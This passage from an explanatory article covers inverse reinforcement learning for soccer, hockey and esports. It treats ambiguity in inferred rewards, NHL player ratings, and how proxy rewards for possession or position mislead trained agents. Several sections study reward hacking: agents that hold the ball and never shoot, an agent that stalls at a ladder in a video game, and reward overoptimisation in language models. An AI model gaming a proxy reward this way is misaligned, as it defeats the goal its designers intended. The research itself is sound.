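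Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. If the analyst treats B as part of the environment, A has six actions in each of the 400 states where A has the ball and five in each of the other 400, which makes 4,400 unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 3,600 independent numbers. The 800 unknowns that remain free are the values of v, one for each state.

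This is a serious problem for reading an inferred reward as a map of what a player cares about. Suppose the analyst colours each state by the average reward that A collects there. That average depends on v(s) and on 0.9 times the average v of the states that follow. Because the discount factor is below 1, for any map, the analyst can solve for a v that produces it. Maps that are brightest near the goal, brightest in the centre circle, or blank all fit the observed play. The choice among them comes from the method's prior or another tie-breaking rule.

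Setting v to 0 everywhere gives the extreme case, a reward of λ log π for each action. This reward is highest for whatever the player does most often, and a player could maximise it without looking ahead. Observed play determines only how much better one action is than another in the same state, counting everything that follows. It does not determine how much of that advantage is immediate reward and how much comes from reaching a better position.

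### Continuous pitches and weighted rewards

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the earlier results to games with a fixed length and continuous positions and actions, as in real matches. The player is noisy in a similar way, and the reward can vary with time. Two rewards then lead to the same play exactly when they differ only by a shaping term, by their values in situations the player has no chance of reaching, or by both.

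Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider a reward that is a weighted sum of chosen quantities, such as goals and shots. Some weights may be impossible to determine even if others are easy. They find the undetermined combinations of weights from the curvature of the function that the analyst minimises to fit the data. The function may be completely flat in some directions, and moving the weights in those directions doesn't change the predicted play. If there are no flat directions, only one set of weights fits, and the squared error in the weights, scaled by the curvature, shrinks roughly as 1/n for n observed matches.

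Suppose the reward in the endless grid game had separate weights for keeping the ball, winning it, losing it and letting B keep it. Adding −0.08, 1.52, −1.52 and 0.08 to those weights, or the same multiple of each number, would not change the best play, so observed play could not determine all four weights. With only two weights, one for goals and one for each step of possession, no change to the weights amounts to shaping, so the play of a noisy player could settle how much possession is worth compared with a goal.

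A unique fit helps an analyst who has reason to believe that the short list covers everything the player cares about. If the list leaves something out, the fitted weights will still be unique but may be wrong.

### Errors in the assumed model of behaviour

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows exactly how the player turns a reward into actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine what happens when this assumption is wrong, as they think it always will be to some degree. Most methods assume that people act optimally apart from random noise, but people also make systematic errors.

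Skalse and Abate study three standard models of behaviour, one of a perfect player and two of noisy ones. For each, they derive conditions on how far the observed policy can depart from the model before the inferred reward goes wrong. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that a better model reduces them.

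An error in λ can be harmless. If the analyst assumes a λ twice as large as the real one in the equation for the noisy player's reward, the term λ log π doubles. The inferred reward is then twice the true one, apart from shaping, so best play stays the same.

A wrong discount factor distorts the inferred reward more. Suppose A plays with a discount factor of 0.9 and the analyst assumes 0.5. One reward that then fits the play perfectly is the true reward plus 0.4 times the average value of the next state. If A moves to a square worth 0.9, because a certain goal is one step away, the inferred reward for the move is 0.36 higher than the true reward, although nobody has scored. Because the analyst assumed A was more short-sighted than it was, the analyst had to explain A's patience by adding rewards for steps before the goal.

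Possession and position can therefore become part of the reward even if the analyst's prior contains nothing about them. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume a completely short-sighted player, one with a discount factor of 0. Under that assumption, the same calculation moves the whole discounted value of the next state into the reward. This is the confusion of means with ends that Marklund and colleagues describe.

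People may not discount by a constant factor. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt) and fits much experimental evidence. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. With k equal to 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 before the person buys the membership. Once the person is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better.

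The person's behaviour depends on how they handle the conflict. Someone who sticks to the original plan will exercise. Someone who fails to foresee the change of mind will pay for the membership, then go home instead of exercising, and someone who foresees it will never join. All three have the same reward function, so an analyst who sees someone avoid the gym can't conclude that they don't value fitness.

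Skalse and Abate extend their noisy model to all three kinds of person. They prove that in nearly every environment of bounded length, more than one reward fits the behaviour. Some of these rewards lead to different best policies under ordinary discounting, unless the person's discounting over the first step matches the ordinary discount factor. The result holds even if the analyst knows exactly how the person discounts and has unlimited data.

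### When the player's rationality is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that without further assumptions, an analyst cannot avoid these errors by inferring both the reward and the model of behaviour from the data. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. A planner can be perfectly rational, biased or perverse.

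For any reward, some planner produces the observed play. Several of the resulting explanations are absurd:

- The player wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed moves whatever the reward is.
- The player gets a reward for each move that it in fact makes, and its planner looks only at the immediate reward.
- The player wants to concede goals and avoid scoring, and its planner always picks the worst available policy for that purpose.

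The third explanation reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner, so the two reversals cancel. It predicts the same moves as the sensible explanation in every situation, including those the analyst has never seen, so observing the player in more games would not help distinguish the two explanations.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the reward and the planner. Any program that outputs a fitting pair can also output the policy with a few more lines, by applying the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines also turn the policy into either of the first two explanations, so those are about as simple as an explanation can be. The third needs only a few more lines than the sensible one.

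The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right answer has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs.

They go further and conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to include every human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and it is weaker for the grid players, who have no such biases. For them the sensible explanation is probably about as simple as the absurd ones, so the analyst still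 can't use simplicity to tell a player who wants to score from one who wants to concede.

The two explanations predict play equally well. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, compares them to two theories in physics that always make the same predictions. But a coach who wants to help the player needs to know which explanation is right, because the two call for opposite advice. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to quantify the risk. If nothing is known about the true reward, then for any policy a helper follows, there is some reward for which its *regret*, the amount it loses compared with the best policy, is at least half the largest regret possible.

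### Assumptions that narrow the set

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and how sensibly they pursue it, and that those judgements often agree. Observation and simplicity can't produce this agreement, so people must share other assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer a reward function from behaviour.

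The soccer experiments relied on assumptions of this kind, which can exclude many rewards even when they are modest. Lin and colleagues assumed that A and B were playing a minimax pair, which ruled out the possibility that a player was trying to lose and doing it badly. They also made an assumption about the structure of the reward by linking all shots from the same square, which removed most of the error that the possession guess had caused.

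Assuming that the match ends at a known time also helps the analyst. On the last step, a noisy player's choices depend only on the immediate reward and any known reward for how the match ends. A player who values only goals will tend to shoot, even from a poor position, because keeping the ball can no longer lead to a goal, while a player who values possession for its own sake still has a reason to keep it.

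Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward stays the same throughout such a game, the player's policies over time can determine it up to a constant. This requires that the player can reach every state, and that different sequences of actions divide the player's time among the states in enough different ways. Observing the player under two sufficiently different sets of rules can also determine the reward up to a constant. If the reward may change over time, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result, it is ambiguous again, because a player who shoots late might only value possession less in the last minute than in the first.

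## Fitting a reward to real match data

For professional matches, unlike the grid game, researchers do not have the players' complete policies, and the same situation seldom occurs twice. They often choose a short list of quantities that might matter, treat the reward as a weighted sum of them, and fit the weights to the recorded actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Team Sports* (Luo, Schulte and Poupart, 2020) applied this method to 4.5 million events from professional ice hockey and found that it failed to learn the importance of goals.

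### Maximum-entropy IRL

Luo and colleagues used a method from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). The analyst first chooses *features*, which are numbers that describe a state, such as 1 if the ball is in the attacking third of the pitch and 0 if it is elsewhere. The reward for a state s is a weighted sum of its features, where f_s is the list of features and θ is the list of weights:

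$$r_\theta(s)=\theta^{\mathsf T}f_s$$

A *trajectory*, written ζ, is a sequence of states, such as one attack. Adding up the features along it gives its *feature count*, and applying the weights to the feature count gives its total reward:

$$f_\zeta=\sum_{s\in\zeta}f_s,\qquad r_\theta(\zeta)=\theta^{\mathsf T}f_\zeta$$

Suppose the weights are 0.1 for each step with the ball in the attacking third and 2 for a goal. An attack that spends 12 steps there and ends in a goal earns 1.2 + 2 = 3.2, the same as an attack that spends 32 steps there and never scores.

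The method then assumes that a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises:

$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\,\theta^{\mathsf T}f_\zeta}}{Z}\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and each p is the chance that an action leads from one state to the next. The two attacks in the example would be equally likely, apart from any difference in the chance that their individual moves succeed.

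Many other distributions would produce the same average feature counts. The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains as choosing the most spread-out distribution consistent with the data.

The last step is to find the weights that make the recorded play most probable. The analyst starts with some weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the log-likelihood L, the logarithm of that probability. For each weight, the direction is the observed feature count minus the count that the current weights predict:

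$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta$$

Here f̃ is the average feature count in the recorded play. If real attacks spend 20 steps in the attacking third and the current weights predict 15, the difference is 5, and the weight on position goes up. If real attacks produce 0.10 goals and the weights predict 0.08, the difference is 0.02, and the weight on goals also goes up, but by only 1/250 as much. With enough updates both differences would shrink to zero, so the goal weight's slower initial increase would not matter. But the method treats a goal as just another event with a certain frequency, and nothing in the calculation marks it as the purpose of the attack.

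The formula also handles luck badly. Suppose a player can either hold the ball or take a shot that goes in one time in ten. Holding the ball and missing are each worth 0, and a goal is worth 5. Before division by Z, the formula gives a weight of 1 to holding the ball, 0.9 to a miss and 0.1 × e⁵, or about 14.8, to a goal. It therefore predicts a goal in 89% of attacks, although even a player who always shot would score in only 10%.

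The same flaw can make an inferred reward for goals far too small. In this example, the noisy player from the discussion of identifiability, with λ set to 1, would shoot 62% of the time and so score in 6.2% of attacks. The formula gives that frequency with a goal reward of only 0.23, although the player's real reward for a goal is 5.

A later version, maximum *causal* entropy, corrects this. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the causal version lets each action depend only on what has happened so far and removes the older version's bonus for randomness in the environment. The 2022 primer recommends the causal version whenever the environment is random. Luo and colleagues start from the older formula as an approximation. They calculate the expected counts from a policy, which may reduce the error, but they do not examine how large the error is in hockey.

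### Ice hockey without the goals

The hockey data cover 1,202 National Hockey League (NHL) games between October 2018 and April 2019. Luo and colleagues describe each state by the goal difference, the period, whether a team has a player advantage, which team is acting and which of only six regions of the rink the event takes place in. These give 1,836 combinations, plus a final state for each team's goals. A state does not include the positions of the other players, so a pass to an unmarked teammate looks the same as a pass into a crowd.

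To deal with two teams, Luo and colleagues estimate the away team's policy from the recorded frequencies of its actions, treat that policy as part of the environment, and infer a reward for the home team. They then swap the roles. They prove that if the opponent's policy stays fixed, a team's policy has the same value in this single-agent problem as in the full game. The opponent's policy is fixed in matches that have already taken place.

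According to Luo and colleagues, the plain method failed to learn the importance of goals mainly because goals are rare. The average game in their data has about 3,800 events, and an NHL game typically has about six goals, so around one event in 630 is a goal. The method also trained erratically and never fully converged, so the small corrections to the weight on goals may not have had time to add up.

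Their repair supplies the missing knowledge by hand. They write down a second reward, r_K, which gives 1 for a goal and 0 for everything else, and add a term that penalises the learned reward for moving away from it:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\;\Big[L(\theta)+\lambda\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\lVert r_\theta-r_K\rVert^2\right)\Big]$$

In this formula, λ sets the strength of the pull, and Luo and colleagues use 1. The exponential is 1 when the two rewards are equal, 0.61 when they are a distance of 1 apart and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The pull therefore almost disappears when the two rewards are far apart, so the starting point matters. Luo and colleagues start training from weights that reproduce the goal reward. With these changes, training became smoother and converged faster.

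The repaired reward still gives high values to many situations without a goal. It averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.13, while the goal reward averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Luo and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a reward that would be informative during the long stretches of play in which nobody scores.

### The reward that fitted best

Luo and colleagues tested how well each reward explained the players' behaviour by calculating the best policies for it and comparing them with the recorded play on two measures. The first, *negative log-likelihood*, is lower when a policy makes the recorded trajectories more probable. The second is a distance between the recorded trajectories and ones generated by the policy. Lower values are better on both measures.

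| Reward | Negative log-likelihood | Distance between trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 185.0 | 13.37 |
| Plain maximum-entropy IRL | 53.9 | 9.71 |
| With the pull towards goals | 49.5 | 7.77 |

The goals-only reward did worst on both measures, although it is the closest of the three to what a hockey team is trying to achieve, so an analyst who chose by fit alone would reject it first. Because the scale is logarithmic, the gap of 131 between the first two rows means that the policy from plain IRL made a typical recorded trajectory about 10⁵⁷ times as probable.

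The comparison favours the learned rewards because Luo and colleagues fitted the weights in those rewards to recorded play, while the goals-only reward had no weights to fit. They do not mention holding out any games for the test. The coarse description of the rink probably also hurts the goals-only reward. A player may pass backwards because other players block the route to the goal, but in a model that omits those players, the pass looks like a strange choice for somebody who wants to score.

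The likelihood is also a poor test of whether a policy would score, because it depends mostly on ordinary passes, carries and recoveries. If a policy were ten times less likely than real players to take the decisive shot, its negative log-likelihood for that trajectory would rise by only 2.3, which is small compared with the gaps in the table. The repaired reward's better fit is therefore weak evidence that it assigns goals the right value.

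### Rating players

Luo and colleagues wanted to rate hockey players. A known drawback of using a goals-only reward for this is that it gives most of the credit to the actions just before a goal, and so to forwards.

An action's *impact* is the value of taking it minus the average value of the state. A player's score is the total impact of his actions over the season. Among the top 50 players on this measure, 32 were defencemen. The Goal Impact Metric, an earlier measure that uses only goals as reward, had one player in its top 50 who was not a forward, and another goal-based measure had none.

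Rewarding good situations has an advantage for coaches and scouts because it credits a defenceman who helps his team by winning the puck and starting an attack, even if nobody scores. The new ratings also had the highest correlation with 10 of 14 standard statistics. For forwards, the correlation with assists was 0.882, compared with 0.757 for the Goal Impact Metric.

There is no correct ranking to compare these results with, however. NHL teams usually dress twice as many forwards as defencemen, so 32 defencemen in the top 50 could reflect a bias in the other direction. The scores are also season totals, not adjusted for playing time. Their strongest correlation, 0.959 among defensive players, was with the number of games played. For the same group, their correlation with points per game, which depends less on how often a player appears, was 0.574, still higher than that of any other measure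 tested.

The repair pulled the reward towards goals, whose importance it had originally missed, but this made little difference to the player ratings. For forwards, the ratings' correlation with assists rose from 0.855 to 0.882, and their correlation with goals rose from 0.812 to 0.824.

### Describing players and controlling an agent

Luo and colleagues distinguish their aim of describing how players behave from the more common aim of building an agent that acts optimally. To describe players, an analyst uses the reward to summarise or rate play that has already happened. A proxy for scoring may do little harm there, because the recorded players were trying to score regardless of the analyst's reward. To build an agent, an engineer trains a new policy to maximise the reward, and the policy has no other information about what it should do.

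An agent trained on the repaired hockey reward could learn to avoid scoring. According to Luo and colleagues' figures, an action is worth 5.19 on average, counting future rewards. A goal ends the episode in their model, so the agent, like the player one step from goal in the earlier example, would score only if the goal was worth more than playing on. They do not report the learned reward for a goal, but if it stayed near its starting value of 1, playing on would usually be worth more.

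Much of the other work on sports data is descriptive. *Learning strategies in table tennis using inverse reinforcement learning* (2014) infers a reward from recorded matches to find out what guides players' shot choices. *Inferring the Strategy of Offensive and Defensive Play in Soccer with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rahimian and Toka, 2022) compares teams using match records from the German Bundesliga. The highest-ranked teams had their largest weights on features known before the match, while the lowest-ranked teams had larger weights on features of the match in progress. Rahimian and Toka interpret this as a difference between planning ahead and reacting.

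*Scouting By Reward* (2026) applies the idea to esports by training a classifier to tell one professional's play from other people's. The classifier's score is then used as a reward to rank candidates by how closely their style resembles the professional's. This reward is designed to measure resemblance, which is enough for a scout looking for a similar player.

*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) also uses a reward for position that was set by hand. It values the actions of all 22 players in 95 matches of Japan's J1 League. Every attacking player receives 0.2 for each tenth of a second that the ball is in the attacking third. A player who shoots receives the estimated value of having the ball at that spot. If that value is a chance of scoring, it is at most 1, so no shot earns a player more than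 he receives when the ball spends half a second in the attacking third. When the ball stays there for ten seconds, each attacker receives 20.

Ide and colleagues calculate what each action is worth if the players go on to behave as they did in the recorded matches. They do not train a policy to maximise the reward, so the reward does not make anyone keep the ball. The weight can still affect their advice. In one example, when they raised it from 0.2 to 1, the best-rated run went forwards and to the right instead of backwards and to the right.

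A descriptive model can also overvalue position so much that its ratings become useless. Ide and colleagues tested an earlier type of model that values each player independently. For attackers without the ball, it rated running forward as the best choice in 99.21% of situations. In their own model, no action was rated best in more than 17.63% of these situations. They caution that the two models differ in several ways, including the reward, so the comparison does not show which of these caused the change.

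In *Towards Optimized Actions in Critical Situations of Soccer Games*, Rahimian, Oroojlooy and Toka (2021) used ordinary reinforcement learning instead of IRL to train a policy for moments when a player under pressure can shoot, put the ball out, commit a foul or lose the ball through an error. They trained it to maximise a reward derived from a neural network that predicts how possessions end. The policy earned more of this reward than the real players in all 104 matches examined. In some situations it chose to foul or put the ball out rather than shoot.

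That preference may be good advice, since a hopeless shot can start a counter-attack, or the policy may have learned to exploit a mistake in the reward. A higher score on the same reward doesn't show which is true, and Rahimian and colleagues considered a trial in real matches too costly to run.

### Agents trained on J1 League attacks

Wakabayashi, Yamazaki and Ohara (2025), in *Construction of Football Agents by Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Relative Positional Information Among Players*, trained agents on an inferred reward. They wanted simulated players to move like real ones, because earlier agents tended to crowd around the ball and shoot too soon.

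The researchers extracted 1,520 sequences, each running from an assist pass to a shot, from 95 J1 League games in 2021 and 2022. Of these, 141 ended in a goal. They inferred the reward only from these 141, using 102 for training and 39 for validation. The agents then played in Google Research Football, a soccer simulator, with four attackers against seven defenders and a goalkeeper.

Wakabayashi and colleagues used a method that is older than maximum-entropy IRL but also matches feature counts. The method trains an agent on the current reward, compares the agent's average features with those of real players, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats. The features describe a player's position relative to the goal, the ball and other players. The researchers added the inferred reward for position to rewards they set by hand for events such as shooting, scoring and losing the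 ball. The reward for goals was also set by hand in the repaired hockey model.

The inferred weights reward attackers for being in good positions:

- **Distance to the goal:** The weight is −0.058 for the player with the ball and between −0.010 and −0.043 for the three others, so all four earn more when they are nearer the goal.
- **Distance to the ball:** The weights for the three players without the ball run from −0.004 to −0.029, which rewards them for staying close to it.
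- **Defenders ahead:** The player with the ball has a weight of −0.066 on the share of defenders between that player and the goal line.
- **Defenders in the passing lane:** Two of the players without the ball have small positive weights, 0.007 and 0.010, on defenders standing between them and the ball. Wakabayashi and colleagues note that these should be negative, because a player who wants a pass should avoid being blocked.

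The agents earn these rewards at every step, whether or not the attack leads to a goal. Wakabayashi and colleagues do not list the sizes of the hand-set rewards, so a reader cannot work out how many steps near the goal are worth as much as scoring.

The researchers judged the agents by how closely they resembled real players. In the next table, the first two columns of numbers measure how much the agents' distributions of positions and actions differed from those of real players, where 0 means the distributions are identical. The last column is the average distance from the goal at which players shot, in the simulator's units.

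| Players | Difference in positions | Difference in actions | Shooting distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real players | – | – | 0.245 |
| Agents without the inferred reward | 0.158 | 0.406 | 0.255 |
| Agents that also imitate recorded actions | 0.095 | 9.950 | 0.289 |
| Agents with the inferred reward | 0.060 | 0.262 | 0.221 |

The inferred reward made the agents' positions and actions more realistic, as intended. But these agents shot from about 10% closer to the goal than real players did, and agents without the inferred reward were more realistic on this measure. Wakabayashi and colleagues present the closer shots as an improvement because the agents approach the goal before shooting. A reward for every step near the goal could also produce this result, because agents would collect more reward by continuing to approach after a real player would have shot.

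Goal counts would help decide between these explanations, but Wakabayashi and colleagues do not report goals, wins or the share of shots that went in. The agents also faced defenders that followed simple fixed rules, so the results do not show how the agents would do against a team that adapted to them.

The weights are limited as evidence about scoring because every attack used to infer them ended in a goal. The method could not compare successful attacks with failed ones, so it will reward the places where players stand before a goal even if they stand in the same places before a miss.

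### Possession and winning

A reward for possession would be less worrying if keeping the ball reliably won matches. *Possession in motion* (Allen, Taberner and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of 1,675 English Premier League matches over five seasons, found a correlation of 0.74 between a team's average possession over a season and its points per game. In a simple linear comparison, possession therefore accounts for a little over half of the variation in points per game between teams' seasons. But Newcastle averaged more points per game than Brighton (1.43 against 1.28) with less possession (45% against 55%).

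Allen and colleagues warn that these associations do not show that possession causes success. Good teams have skilful players, who can both keep the ball and score. The top six teams had 59% of possession against the other fourteen, but only 50% against one another, and their points per game fell from 2.2 to 1.4. The strength of the opponent could explain both changes.

Playing at home may have a similar effect. Johnson, Hales and Pitts (2026), in *Playing surface, match outcomes, and formation usage patterns in Major League Soccer*, analysed 3,383 matches. On grass, home teams averaged 52% of possession and won 50% of their matches, while away teams averaged 48% and won 26%. Four percentage points of possession are unlikely to have nearly doubled the number of wins.

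The association is much less consistent in individual matches. FIFA's *#Possession analysis* (2023) reports that at the 2022 men's World Cup, teams with less possession than their opponents won 26 matches and teams with more won 23. This small difference could be chance, but it shows no sign of the strong relationship in the season averages. *A systematic review about the performance indicators related to ball possession* describes conflicting results across competitions, with some studies finding that winners have more of the ball and others no clear relationship.

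The score can also affect possession. A team that is ahead may defend its lead and let its opponents have the ball, which would make possession look harmful even if it had helped the team take the lead. Where a team has the ball matters too. One study in the review found that winning teams' advantage in possession at the 2014 World Cup was greatest in the final third of the pitch.

An analyst who infers a reward from strong teams will see a lot of both possession and winning in the data. Rewarding every step with the ball uses that season-long association to guide single decisions, such as whether to shoot now or pass back and keep the ball.

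## What a policy does when it maximises possession or position

A player trained to maximise a reward for possession may still shoot at every chance, or it may never shoot. This depends on the discount factor, how often the opponent wins the ball and how large the possession reward is compared with the reward for a goal.

### Hold or score

Suppose the side with the ball receives p on every step and the other side loses p. When a side scores, it receives 1 and the other side loses 1. The discount factor is 0.9. A side that holds the ball still has it on the next step with probability q. A shot always goes in, and after a goal each side is equally likely to restart with the ball. Both sides follow the same rule, either to hold the ball or to shoot.

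If having the ball is worth W, then not having it is worth −W, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Holding therefore gives

$$W=p+0.9\,[\,qW-(1-q)W\,],\qquad\text{so}\qquad W_{\text{hold}}=\frac{p}{1-0.9(2q-1)}.$$

A side that scores at once receives p for the step and 1 for the goal. The restart favours neither side, so play after it adds 0 on average, and scoring is worth 1 + p. The next table compares the two options for p = 0.5 and gives the value of p below which scoring is better.

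| Chance of keeping the ball (q) | Holding, p = 0.5 | Scoring, p = 0.5 | Scoring is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.79 | 1.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.50 | 1.22 |

The first threshold is slightly higher than the 0.1 in the earlier example with no opponent, because here the policy receives the reward for a goal on the same step as the shot.

With a reward of 0.5 for possession, the player scores whenever it can against strong opponents, who win the ball on a quarter of steps, but never shoots against weak ones, who win it on one step in ten. An engineer who tests the player only against strong opponents will therefore miss the failure.

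The thresholds stay the same if the opponent always shoots, but holding then leads to a net loss of goals. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.9, a player with the ball expects 2.19 from holding and 1.50 from shooting, so it holds. Counting only goals, shooting is worth 1 and holding is worth −1.41, because a player that holds never scores and concedes every time it loses the ball.

A higher discount factor makes the problem worse. At 0.99, the threshold for a player who never loses the ball falls from 0.11 to 0.01. Difficult shots also make it worse. If a shot goes in with probability g and a miss leads to the same even restart, every threshold is multiplied by g, so at q = 0.9 a shot with g = 0.5 is worth taking only if p is below about 0.19.

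In the soccer grid experiments, a goal added almost nothing to the reward inferred for the player that lost every decided game. Under that reward, holding the ball is better whenever the player is more likely than not to keep it.

### Standing near the goal

Unlike a reward for possession, a reward for position can continue after an opponent wins the ball. Suppose a player receives m for every step it stands in front of the goal, with or without the ball. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing there forever is worth 10m. If the player has the ball and scores, it receives 1 but has to restart further away, and it gets back in front of the goal n steps later. Scoring once and then returning to stand there is worth 1 + m + 0.9ⁿ × 10m.

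If the way back takes 5 steps, scoring is better as long as m is below 0.32. At 10 steps this threshold falls to 0.18, and for very long distances it approaches 0.11. The same reward can therefore work on a small training pitch and fail on a full-sized one. A strong opponent does not protect against this failure, although it did with the reward for possession.

Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give numbers for the small environment that Marklund and colleagues built to study the confusion of means with ends. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Occasionally it reaches an instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M, and then return to the common state. Van Roy supposes that the proxy reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20.

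Suppose the agent waits 100 steps on average in the common state. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 1.05M in proxy reward, or about 0.01M per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 0.05M per step, so the agent stays there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. The agent stays whenever the average wait is longer than 19 steps. In soccer, the wait corresponds to the time between one good chance and the next.

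Van Roy also describes a real agent that got stuck this way. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers trained an agent on a reward learned from people's choices between short clips of play, and the agent stalled at the top of the ladder. According to Van Roy, people had preferred clips in which the agent approached the key, and the learned reward made being close to the key an end in itself.

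### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can break its connection with the intended objective, all of which can occur in soccer.

*Regressional* effects come from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest measurement also selects for error. Suppose an analyst rates attacking moves, and the moves' true quality and the rating errors follow bell curves of equal width. A move rated 4 points above average is then typically only 2 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect measure can avoid this effect, but it is the mildest, because the highest-rated moves are still better than average.

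*Extremal* effects occur when optimisation goes beyond the range in which people observed the link between the proxy and the goal. The strong association between possession and points in the Premier League comes from teams that had ordinary shares of the ball and were all trying to score. Up to a point, a team that keeps the ball better has more chances to shoot, but once it keeps the ball by not shooting, more possession means fewer goals.

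*Causal* effects occur when somebody changes the measure without changing what linked it to the goal. Skilful players both keep the ball and score, but rewarding a team for possession does not make its players more skilful. Two defenders can raise their team's possession by passing back and forth to each other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a similar risk for language models, where a reward may favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long.

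*Adversarial* effects require another agent with its own aims. An opponent who notices that a player values possession can let it have the ball near the halfway line and guard the goal. The agent receiving the incentive can also cause the effect. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. The learner that Andre and Teller rewarded for touching the ball did something similar when it stood still and touched the ball repeatedly.

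The four effects often occur together, and the classification does not predict how much harm each will do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) address part of that question in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how likely very large gaps are. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. With a possession reward, the gap is small in most attacks, because players soon shoot or lose the ball, but very large in the rare case where a player keeps it.

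### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Early in training, a proxy often looks like a success. Karwowski and colleagues explain the later decline with geometry. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which counts how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

A policy's total expected reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never acts at random. Training on a reward means moving through the solid in the direction that raises the reward fastest.

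A version with only two quantities shows how this works. Suppose nobody can take the ball, play stops after a goal, and the discount factor is again 0.9. Three policies form the corners of a triangle:

| Policy | Discounted steps with the ball | Discounted goals |
|---|---|---|
| Lose the ball at once | 1 | 0 |
| Score at once | 1 | 1 |
| Hold the ball for ever | 10 | 0 |

Random mixtures of the three fill the inside of the triangle. An untrained player might start at 2 steps of possession and 0.3 goals. If the proxy gives 0.2 per step and 1 per goal, the fastest way to raise it is to add 0.2 steps for every extra goal. Goals rise to about 0.88, where the player reaches the triangle's edge between scoring at once and holding for ever.

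Once at the edge, the player cannot increase both possession and goals. Moving along the edge towards holding adds 9 steps of possession for each goal given up. Those steps are worth 1.8 and the goal is worth 1, so the player moves towards holding and its goals fall to 0. The proxy reward rises throughout, from 0.7 at the start to 1.3 when the player reaches the edge and 2 at the end.

With a possession reward of 0.1, the two training runs look nearly identical until the player reaches the edge, which it does at almost the same place. But 9 steps of possession are worth only 0.9 in this run, so the player turns the other way and ends up scoring at once.

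Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards by the angle between their directions, after removing the parts that cannot affect how policies rank. In the triangle, setting the possession reward to 0.1 puts the proxy about 6 degrees from the true reward, and setting it to 0.2 puts it about 11 degrees away. They show that if the angle is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, the first stretch of the training path always raises the true reward. Each time the path meets a new face, it changes direction and may start to lower the true reward. This risk grows as training continues, because the path gains less and less proxy reward per unit of distance.

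To find out how often the decline occurs, they generated small grid worlds, cliffs, trees and random environments. They mixed the true reward with a second, random reward in varying proportions and trained policies on the mixtures with increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. The drop tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward. It was also slightly larger for more patient agents, as the hold-or-score thresholds suggest, although that correlation was only 0.07.

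The 19.3% figure comes from proxies drawn at random, so it is not an estimate for soccer, where a possession reward favours a particular policy, holding the ball, that conflicts with scoring. The figure also excludes proxies that lower the true reward from the start.

### Stopping before the fall

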